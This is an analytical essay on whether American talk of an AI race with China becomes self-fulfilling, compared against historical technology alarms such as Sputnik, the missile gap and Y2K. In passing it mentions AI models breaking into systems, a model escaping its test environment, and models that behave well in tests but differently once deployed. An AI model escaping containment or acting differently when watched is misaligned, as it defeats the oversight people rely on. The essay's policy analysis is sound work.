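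These percentages are illustrative because nobody can measure enmity between countries on this scale. The model also treats enmity as fixed, so it shows what would happen if speeches raised enmity, but not whether they do. It assumes one finish line and no government that could impose rules on every team. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, readers of the paper suggested adding such a regulator, and one pointed out that a team may need some kinds of safety to make its AI work at all. Precautions of that kind would not slow the team down.

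### Whether China is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that American actors invented most of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence about China in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025). They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. The country's leaders have not made AGI a national target and want AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. There is no sign of a large investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project.

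The AI+ Initiative fits this description better than the 2026 five-year plan, which mentions exploring paths to general AI. But the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as Transformer points out, so the phrase may suggest a widely useful technology more than a machine that surpasses people. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

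CSET disagrees, saying that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". It says China backs several approaches at once, including large language models, systems modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, a Chinese programme to put AI into robots and factories could serve both to spread AI through the economy and to pursue AGI. American analysts who treat these goals as alternatives might then underestimate China's ambitions.

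The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. China funds research that could lead to AGI, as CSET says, but a race to AGI also means hurrying because a country thinks the first to build it will gain lasting dominance. Neither the plans nor CSET's examples show that Chinese leaders think this way. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* falls between the two sides, contrasting China's several races with America's obsession with a single race to AGI. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Transformer that Chinese developers were racing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products.

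Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is weaker for Chinese companies than for the Chinese government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. A Chinese company could therefore build AGI first even if the government never made it a goal. Transformer replies that these companies invest a fraction of what American ones do. For example, it compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised, including from its stock market listing, with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. This shows that Zhipu has less money, but it could still be trying to build AGI as fast as it can.

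A secret government programme is also possible, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall and two other researchers, argues that neither the United States nor China yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The paper also cites an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". It concludes that China does not yet appear to be racing, but may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. That seems the best reading of the public evidence.

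### How Chinese officials and experts have reacted

The best evidence for the third step, in which cautious people lose influence, is a remark by one person. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan while Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. The plan begins by saying the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

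The remark describes the step almost exactly, but it comes second-hand from an unnamed person who had a reason to blame Washington. At the same conference, however, China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a plan for governing AI that called for safety, reliability and controllability. Chinese experts had also launched a national AI safety association with government support that February. People who wanted guardrails evidently still had some influence, though they might have had more without the American plan.

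In 2026 Chinese officials repeatedly rejected the language of a race. When a reporter asked about the global AI race in June, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026). Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reports that in August another spokesperson, Lin Jian, opposed "camp-based confrontation" in response to a report that Washington planned to tell members of an American-led AI partnership that they could not also join similar initiatives. In September Mao answered American accusations of copying by crediting China's progress to self-reliance, and called on the two AI powers to cooperate more, according to People's Daily Online's *外交部「中国と米国は共にAI大国、協力を強化すべき」* (2026).

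Xie Feng, China's ambassador to Washington, partly accepted the race metaphor, telling Newsweek that the US-China relationship should be "a race of catching up with one another", not a wrestling match with a winner and a loser. In the same interview, quoted in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026), he asked for "guardrails and brakes" in place of an arms race. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), Beijing Review likewise accepted that the two countries would compete, and asked whether they could do so without domination or permanent confrontation.

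These statements are weak evidence about Chinese intentions, because a government that was secretly racing would also want its rival to relax, and one that was behind in chips would want fewer American restrictions. The statements do show that Chinese officials see a diplomatic advantage in rejecting race language.

Some Chinese experts distrust American caution as well. In September 2026, while Americans were arguing about whether to slow AI development, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported that Chinese experts saw both sides as trying to contain China. Sputnik is a Russian state news agency with an interest in stirring up this suspicion, so its report is weak evidence of how common the view is. If many people in Beijing do share it, gentler American language would not reassure them.

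### Words and export controls

*The Construction of US-China Strategic Competition*, the study of American and Chinese documents, provides the only statistical evidence. It dates the lasting turn to hostility to March 2018 in Washington and May 2019 in Beijing. Confrontational American statements tended to come before a harder Chinese line, while Chinese writing about the country's own strength, interests or national pride did not predict one. We would expect this pattern if American hostility provoked China, but the study covers relations in general, not AI.

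The effects of the words are also hard to separate from the effects of the policies that came with them. In March 2018 President Trump announced tariffs on Chinese goods, and in May 2019 his administration restricted American sales to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Chinese officials could have been reacting to these measures rather than to the speeches.

The same problem arises with AI. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for ways, possibly including its dealings with Taiwan, to put pressure on the United States. Chinese companies can measure what they lose when they cannot buy a chip, whereas a speech about winning causes them no direct loss. Export controls are therefore a more likely cause of China's push for self-reliance than talk of Sputnik.

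Talk of a race may still have contributed indirectly, by helping to produce the chip controls. According to The Wire China, the Biden administration reportedly restricted chip exports partly to stay ahead of China in AGI. If officials wrongly believed there was a race and the controls pushed China into one, their belief was self-fulfilling. But they also had military reasons for the controls, and might have imposed them without any thought of AGI. The Trump administration has since allowed exports of some advanced chips to China, which would be surprising if it believed it was in an all-out race.

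There are some signs of the fourth step, in which China's response looks like confirmation of the race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States for security reasons. An American who already believed in the race would probably see both as proof, but neither shows that China was responding to American language. A bank may lend to a growing industry for ordinary reasons, and the travel advice could be purely defensive.

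### Joint research

In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested how Americans judge research with Chinese partners. Participants read about an invented National Science Foundation proposal in which American scientists would work with colleagues in either Germany or China, with the country chosen at random. The proposal was described as peer-reviewed and approved, unclassified and not subject to export controls. The participants were 1,249 people who work on foreign policy, including current and former officials, think tank staff and academics, and 7,154 scientists based in the United States.

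| Group | Partner | Fund without conditions | Fund with conditions | Do not fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy community | Germany | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| Policy community | China | 28% | 60% | 13% |
| Scientists | Germany | 48% | 51% | 2% |
| Scientists | China | 30% | 66% | 5% |

Most people who withheld full support for the Chinese partnership wanted to attach conditions, such as partners with no military ties or a ban on using the results for surveillance, rather than block it. The gap in support was about the same among scientists who had already worked with colleagues in China, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain it.

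The experiment varied the partner's country, not the wording, so it cannot show that talk of a race caused the reluctance. Concern about spying or human rights could have produced the same answers. Germany is a close ally, and the gap might have been smaller if a country such as Brazil had been used instead. The experiment covered batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science, and the results for AI might differ. Researchers could isolate the effect of talk of a race by giving all participants the Chinese proposal and adding a sentence about a technology race for half of them.

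Americans who propose working with China on AI safety can also face political attacks. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation at a 2026 event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who heads the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said that politicians who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. The third step of the argument can therefore happen in the United States too, and this case is better documented than the one from Shanghai. The criticism did not, however, stop Sanders from proposing a ban on superintelligence that September.

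### Official talks in 2026

Despite years of talk of a race, the United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and held more in September 2026. On 16 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*). Four days later he met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that officials discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI. Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to keep talking about AI safety. According to Xie, President Xi Jinping's visit later that week included "the first AI Dialogue", and the countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

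On 10 November Bessent said Trump had ordered a dialogue on superintelligence. It would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in control of them (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)).

The talks are evidence against any strong claim that race language makes cooperation impossible, since Bessent had used such language himself. In a clip played on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, he calls the United States the world leader in AI, says that China is "trailing substantially" and wants to keep that lead. In the race model, a leader that believes it is well ahead can take more safety precautions, so Bessent's confidence may have made talks easier. In another clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", which suggests a closer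 contest and a much worse defeat.

The new talks might have come sooner if officials had spoken differently, but there is no good way to check. The summer's break-ins by AI models may also have persuaded both governments that they shared a problem.

It is too early to say what the talks will achieve. The next round was due in November, but by mid-month the governments had not announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). These details matter in the race model. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust because it lowers enmity, but find that the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing about one another's capabilities. If an American official warned Beijing that a model had broken out of its test environment, China would learn that the United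 States was being honest, but also that it had a model capable of breaking out.

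## Earlier technology alarms compared

Americans worried about a rival's technology several times before AI, and we know the outcomes of the older cases. We can compare these alarms by asking whether the threat was real, who raised the alarm, how quickly money or laws followed, what happened to safety and civil liberties, and when people discovered their mistakes.

### Sputnik

Polls suggest that the American public reacted to Sputnik in October 1957 more calmly than popular accounts of a national panic describe. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of a meeting held a year after the launch, collects several of these polls. In an Opinion Research Corporation poll, 13 per cent of people thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least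 level with the Soviet Union. Half the people Gallup asked in Washington and Chicago considered Sputnik a blow to American prestige. In Minnesota, 65 per cent believed the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months.

Sputnik alarmed politicians and journalists more than it alarmed the public, though they assumed the public shared their alarm. *Eisenhower for Our Time* reports the historian Yanek Mieczkowski's view that "elite voices" created the crisis, some of them sincere and others looking for political advantage or research grants. Democratic Senator Stuart Symington called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles and blamed President Eisenhower's tight budgets. In January 1958 Lyndon Johnson, the Senate Democratic leader, told his caucus that the winners of the space race would have "total control over the earth". Some people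 now say much the same about the first country to build superintelligence.

The public's confidence didn't last. American Heritage reports that Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles. Alarming press coverage may have persuaded them, though about half of Americans had already told the Opinion Research Corporation that the United States was behind to some degree.

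The danger was partly real. The Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile in August 1957, and the same type of rocket launched Sputnik. But Soviet engineers had not yet made a nuclear warhead small enough to fit the missile and could not be sure the missile would land near its target.

Eisenhower did not know about those weaknesses, but he had other reasons to stay calm. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles of the Defense Department told him that the army's Redstone rocket could have put a satellite into orbit at least a year earlier. According to NASA, Quarles also thought the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally". Sputnik had flown over other countries without diplomatic protest, which made it easier for the United States to send up spy satellites later. Ryan and Keeley confirm in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the launch did not surprise the government. Eisenhower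 kept the spy satellite plans secret, and his public assurances sounded complacent to many people.

New institutions followed within a year of Sputnik's launch. The government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) for military research on 7 February 1958, according to DARPA's *The Sputnik Surprise*. Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA on 29 July and the National Defense Education Act on 2 September. NASA was less new than it appeared, because Eisenhower's science advisers had recommended building it around an existing aeronautics agency.

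Research budgets were already growing before Sputnik's launch. Here are the annual figures from the NSF, one of several government agencies that funded university research. Fiscal years began in July at the time.

| Fiscal year | NSF budget | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | $16.0 million | +28% |
| 1957 (ended before Sputnik) | $38.6 million | +142% |
| 1958 | $49.5 million | +28% |
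| 1959 | $132.9 million | +168% |

The NSF's budget had more than doubled in the last full year before Sputnik. The 1959 increase was much larger in dollars, and the NSF describes it as Congress's response to Sputnik. Later writers exaggerate that increase. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* says that the agency's funding tripled in a year and grew more than tenfold by the end of the decade, but funding did not reach ten times its 1958 level until 1968.

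*The Cold War, Technology and the American University* (Douglass, 1999) argues that Sputnik expanded an existing pattern of federal support for research rather than creating one. Total federal spending on research and development rose from $2.7 billion in 1955 to more than $15 billion in 1965, mostly for defence and space. Much of the increase came after President Kennedy decided in 1961 to send people to the Moon, so Sputnik was only one of the causes.

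The education act is the best evidence that an alarm can change a law. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had set up committees on the shortage of scientists and engineers in 1953 and on higher education in 1956 (Johanningmeier, 2012, *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration*). But Congress had refused to pay for much. Douglass counts about 50 bills for student loans or scholarships in 1956, all of which failed. The Senate had passed education funding bills in each of the previous three Congresses, but the House let them die, according to a Senate history page quoted by STS Infrastructures.

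On the day Sputnik first orbited the Earth, Senate committee clerk Stewart McClure wrote to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, suggesting that he present an education bill as a defence measure. Hill and Representative Carl Elliott called it the National Defense Education Act, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Elliott had gone to Congress years before Sputnik, hoping to create scholarships for students (WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*). In its first year, the act provided $30.5 million for student loans at 1,201 colleges and universities, as well as 1,000 graduate fellowships (NSF, 1959).

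This case passes all three causal checks. The act came after the alarm, Congress gave national security as its reason, and the earlier failures suggest that it would not have passed in 1958 without the alarm. Elliott and Hill did not get the idea from Sputnik, but the alarm over it got them the votes. It is impossible to tell how many of those votes were due to the satellite and how many to the word "defense".

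The act also restricted civil liberties. Students who took its money had to swear a loyalty oath, as Today in Civil Liberties History records, and sign a statement that they did not support subversive organisations. Several universities, including Harvard and Yale, withdrew from the loan programme in protest. Congress repealed the requirement for the statement in 1962.

### The missile gap

The belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers. At a 1955 air show, Soviet pilots flew the same bombers past foreign observers several times, and the observers counted them each time. American intelligence came to expect 500 Soviet bombers by 1961. When CIA analysts showed that Soviet factories could not be building so many, other officials concluded that the Soviet Union must be building missiles instead. The journalist Fred Kaplan, speaking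 in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, says these officials applied the same figure of 500 to missiles.

Estimates also varied with the interests of the people who made them. In 1960 the US Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, expected about 200 Soviet missiles by the middle of 1961. The army and navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between (Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*). They all had much the same evidence, a few test flights and rough guesses about factories.

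The CIA did not stand to gain funding from a large Soviet force, but it too found a small one hard to accept. Its analysts believed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, and Kaplan says they hesitated to report numbers too small for that purpose. They were inferring Soviet strength from assumed Soviet goals. Someone who is sure that China wants to dominate the world through superintelligence could easily make the same mistake about Chinese AI.

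Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and 1960. In February 1961, soon after he took office, his Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet missile programme. Satellite photographs later confirmed this. By September, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), American intelligence put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers that could reach the United States, though the air force still believed there were about 50. Even the lower estimate was too high, since later evidence showed that the Soviet Union had deployed its first intercontinental missile at only four launchers. Writers often give this later figure for 1961.

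The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of western Europe. These missiles threatened American allies, but the American debate had concentrated on longer-range ones, of which the Soviet Union had very few.

The correction came about four years after the alarm, too late to prevent an expensive response. The government had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird, and the missile gap had been in America's favour since 1961 at the latest, probably since 1959. McNamara later told Kennedy in a taped conversation that the myth "did great harm to the nation". Yet even after learning the truth, their administration ordered a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles instead of returning to the country's earlier plans.

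The worry in 1958 was understandable. Soviet secrecy was extreme, Khrushchev boasted of mass-producing missiles, and no president could easily tell the public that Khrushchev was bluffing. The historian Timothy Naftali says Russian records show that Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength because they were weak and feared an American attack. Their bluff encouraged the American build-up they feared. Preparing for a large Soviet missile force was reasonable, but the evidence never justified treating such a force as the most likely case.

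### Japan's thinking machines

The closest precedent for the AI race is a research project that Japan's trade ministry began in 1982. The ministry wanted to build a "fifth generation" of computers within ten years. These computers would run many processors at once, reason from stored knowledge, understand speech and translate languages.

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could come to dominate computing. They asked for an American programme on the scale of the space shuttle. Feigenbaum had co-founded companies that sold AI software and would probably have gained from such a programme. The warning was also plausible, because Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips.

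The US government acted quickly. In October 1983 DARPA published a plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, with about $600 million for the first five years. DARPA promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help admirals manage battles. In 1984 Congress passed a law that made it easier for competing companies to do joint research, which several American computer firms had already begun in response to Japan.

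The United States spent an extra $1 billion on DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman in *Strategic Computing* (2002). That was more than twice what Japan spent on its Fifth Generation project, which The New York Times put at a little over $400 million in 1992. DARPA had funded AI since the 1960s and President Reagan was raising military spending generally, so Japan was not the only reason for the initiative. The Japanese project probably made it larger and easier to sell to Congress.

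Neither country built a thinking machine. The Japanese researchers produced working parallel computers that few companies wanted, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone. DARPA's vehicle could follow roads on a test site but was far from ready for a battlefield, and the agency cut its AI spending in the late 1980s. American researchers did make progress in parallel computing, speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, which shows that an alarm can lead to useful research even if people are wrong about the rival.

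The initiative also drew safety objections. In 1984 the group Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility argued that the armed forces would come to rely on AI in situations too unpredictable to test for beforehand. The initiative failed to build AI that could be used this way, which postponed the problem.

Americans who cited China's 2017 AI plan as proof of a coming Chinese lead repeated the mistake, made earlier about Japan, of treating a government's plan as an achievement. Japan had announced a goal that nobody knew how to reach. Its failure does not show that China will fail too, because Chinese companies already offer AI models only months behind the best American ones, while Japan's project never produced a serious competitor to American products.

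### Suspicion of Asian Americans

Fear of Japanese industry led to violence in the United States. In June 1982 two white men in the Detroit area beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, who died four days later. A witness heard one of them blame Chin for putting Americans out of work. That man was a supervisor at the carmaker Chrysler, and the other, his stepson, had lost his job in the industry. Neither went to prison for the killing. That year the Michigan congressman John Dingell had blamed "little yellow men" for the car industry's troubles.

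The Fifth Generation project can't have caused the killing, because the fear behind the attack was about cars, not computers, and most Americans had not yet heard of the project. But the case shows how anger at a foreign country's companies can turn into violence against Americans, here against one whose family did not come from that country.

In 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative to stop the theft of trade secrets. That year Christopher Wray, the director of the FBI, described China as a "whole-of-society" threat. Many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed links to Chinese institutions rather than spying. MIT Technology Review found in 2021 that 88 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and only about a quarter of the cases included charges of economic espionage.

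Defenders of the China Initiative could explain its high proportion of people with ties to China by arguing that Chinese theft of technology was real and that a programme aimed at China would naturally involve many such people. This argument explains less well why the initiative shifted away from espionage. The Justice Department ended the initiative in February 2022, acknowledging that it had created a harmful perception of bias.

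The initiative covered many technologies, so talk of an AI race alone does not explain it. Some politicians justified similar measures by invoking the Cold War. In 2021 three Republican senators proposed a bill to stop Chinese citizens from getting visas for graduate study in science and technology. One of them, Tom Cotton, compared admitting such students to letting Soviet scientists into important American laboratories. Congress did not pass the bill.

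Such measures can be self-defeating, because American AI research relies heavily on people born in China. In a survey published in 2023 by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, 72 per cent of scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. People who felt strongly about this were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower.

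### The "Computenik"

In the spring of 2002 the Earth Simulator, a Japanese supercomputer built to model the climate, became the fastest in the world, about five times as fast as the best American machine. The American computer scientist Jack Dongarra told The New York Times that "we have a Computenik on our hands".

Unlike DeepSeek's R1, the Earth Simulator put another country ahead of the United States, at least on the standard speed test. The alarm came mainly from specialists, and the response was modest. In 2004 Congress authorised roughly $50 million to $60 million a year for a faster-computer programme at the Department of Energy. IBM's Blue Gene/L regained the record for the United States that autumn. But IBM had announced the Blue Gene project in 1999, so the American recovery was under way before the alarm began.

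The Earth Simulator does not seem to have led anyone to relax a safety rule or accuse Japanese scientists of spying. Japan was an ally, its economy had stagnated for a decade, and nobody felt threatened by a climate model. People's reactions seem to depend less on the speed of a rival's machine than on what they think the rival will do with it.

### Alarms about harm

People sometimes fear what a technology might do by itself, whoever owns it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer.

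The biologists raised the alarm themselves. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments they considered most dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into rules in June 1976, and universities that broke them could lose federal grants.

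Researchers accepted containment rules while competing with one another, partly because their main rivals had to follow similar rules. Several groups were trying to copy the human insulin gene, which promised fame and money. The rules were so strict that in 1978 a Harvard team took its experiments to a British military laboratory that had the necessary containment.

The feared disease never appeared. As evidence of safety accumulated, the NIH began to relax its rules, with a major revision taking effect in January 1979. Some scientists later regretted the alarm, which had delayed useful research and prompted Congress to consider much harsher laws. But nobody could have been confident in 1974 that the research was safe, and finding out was worth a pause of several months. The alarm was also easier to correct than the missile gap, because loosening a laboratory rule is simpler than giving up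 a thousand missiles.

The year 2000 computer problem raised the opposite difficulty, which was how to judge a warning after people had acted on it. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Engineers knew about the problem long before 1993, when the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager publicised it in an article, "Doomsday 2000". Companies and governments spent perhaps $300 billion or more worldwide on repairs. Congress passed laws in 1998 and 1999 to encourage companies to share information about the problem and to limit lawsuits over it.

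Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. American spy satellites stopped sending usable information for a time, and an error in a British laboratory gave some pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. Many people concluded that the Y2K alarm had been a hoax.

Officials who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor can argue that disaster never came because their warnings worked. The same defence is easier to check for the Y2K bug, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see whether its programs failed. These tests found many faults, so the threat was real.

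It is less clear that the repairs needed to cost so much. Italy, Russia and other countries that started late and spent much less also had few problems. They are an imperfect comparison because they depended less on computers and could use fixes others had already developed. Still, their experience suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was unnecessary, perhaps because consultants were selling the repairs and managers feared lawsuits.

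### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben offers a general account of why such worries return. A new technology spreads, especially among children, and adults begin to fear its effects. Politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists start again with little theory to build on, and before they have good evidence, people begin to worry about a newer technology. Orben traces this pattern from radio in the 1940s through television and video games to social media.

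Parts of this fit the alarms about rivals. Fear of a missile gap followed fear of a bomber gap, with little reflection on the first mistake, and commentators called DeepSeek a Sputnik moment as if the earlier alarm about Japanese AI had never happened.

The rest of Orben's account fits these cases badly. After Sputnik, Congress passed remedies without waiting for research on whether the United States was behind, and the evidence about missiles came later. The biologists of 1974 were experts on the technology they feared, and their research settled much of the question within a few years. Everyone knew the date by which the worry about the year 2000 would end. Orben's cycle describes fear of chatbots' effects on children better than fear of losing a race to China.

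### How AI differs

| Alarm | Was the threat real? | Who raised it? | Money or law | Safety and civil liberties | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Partly; the rocket was real but not yet a good weapon | Opposition politicians, the press, some scientists | New agencies and an education act within a year | Loyalty oath for students | American satellite within four months |
| Missile gap, 1957 | No large Soviet lead | Air force, opposition politicians | About a dozen weapons programmes at once | A larger nuclear arms race | 1961 |
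| Fifth Generation, 1982 | Real ambition, little result | An AI scientist and a writer | $1 billion over ten years | Worries about unreliable military AI | By 1992 |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | Yes, on speed | Computer scientists | Small programme in 2004 | No clear effect | American machine regained the lead in 2004 |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Uncertain at first, then small | The researchers themselves | Pause at once, rules in two years | Stricter safety | Rules relaxed from 1979 |
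| Year 2000 problem, 1993 | Yes, but of disputed size | Engineers and consultants | Perhaps $300 billion; laws in 1998 and 1999 | Repairs made computers safer | 1 January 2000 |

Of the four alarms about rivals, only the one over the Earth Simulator involved a country that was clearly ahead in the technology the worried people cared about. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and writers remember dramatic mistakes more readily than warnings that proved right. Still, the table is a reason to ask for evidence when somebody says that a rival has taken the lead.

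AI differs from all these cases in who pays for it. By the mid-1960s, Douglass reports, the federal government paid for about 70 per cent of American research. According to Marginal Revolution, large technology companies now spend more than $200 billion a year on research and development, which is more than the federal government spends. Public spending in response to an alarm can therefore speed up AI less than it sped up science after Sputnik. The government also has less control over safety. The NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold grants, but AI companies would hardly notice losing one.

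AI also reaches the public much faster. Anyone can test a Chinese model soon after its release, which was impossible with Soviet missiles, so a false claim about Chinese products should last weeks rather than four years. The public still cannot check claims about models that companies keep to themselves or about secret military systems. Rapid use also makes mistakes harder to undo. Biologists could hold back a doubtful experiment, but by the time a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model, millions of customers may already be using it, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are free to download.

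Finally, people fear both China and AI itself, and the two fears call for different remedies. People who feared a missile gap wanted to build missiles faster, while those who worried about recombinant DNA wanted to pause and check that the research was safe. Evidence that American models are far more capable than Chinese ones should calm people who worry about losing the race, but alarm those who worry about losing control of AI. The first group can compare published models to see who is ahead. The second has no test as reliable as setting a computer's clock forward to check for the Y2K bug, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently once people rely on it.
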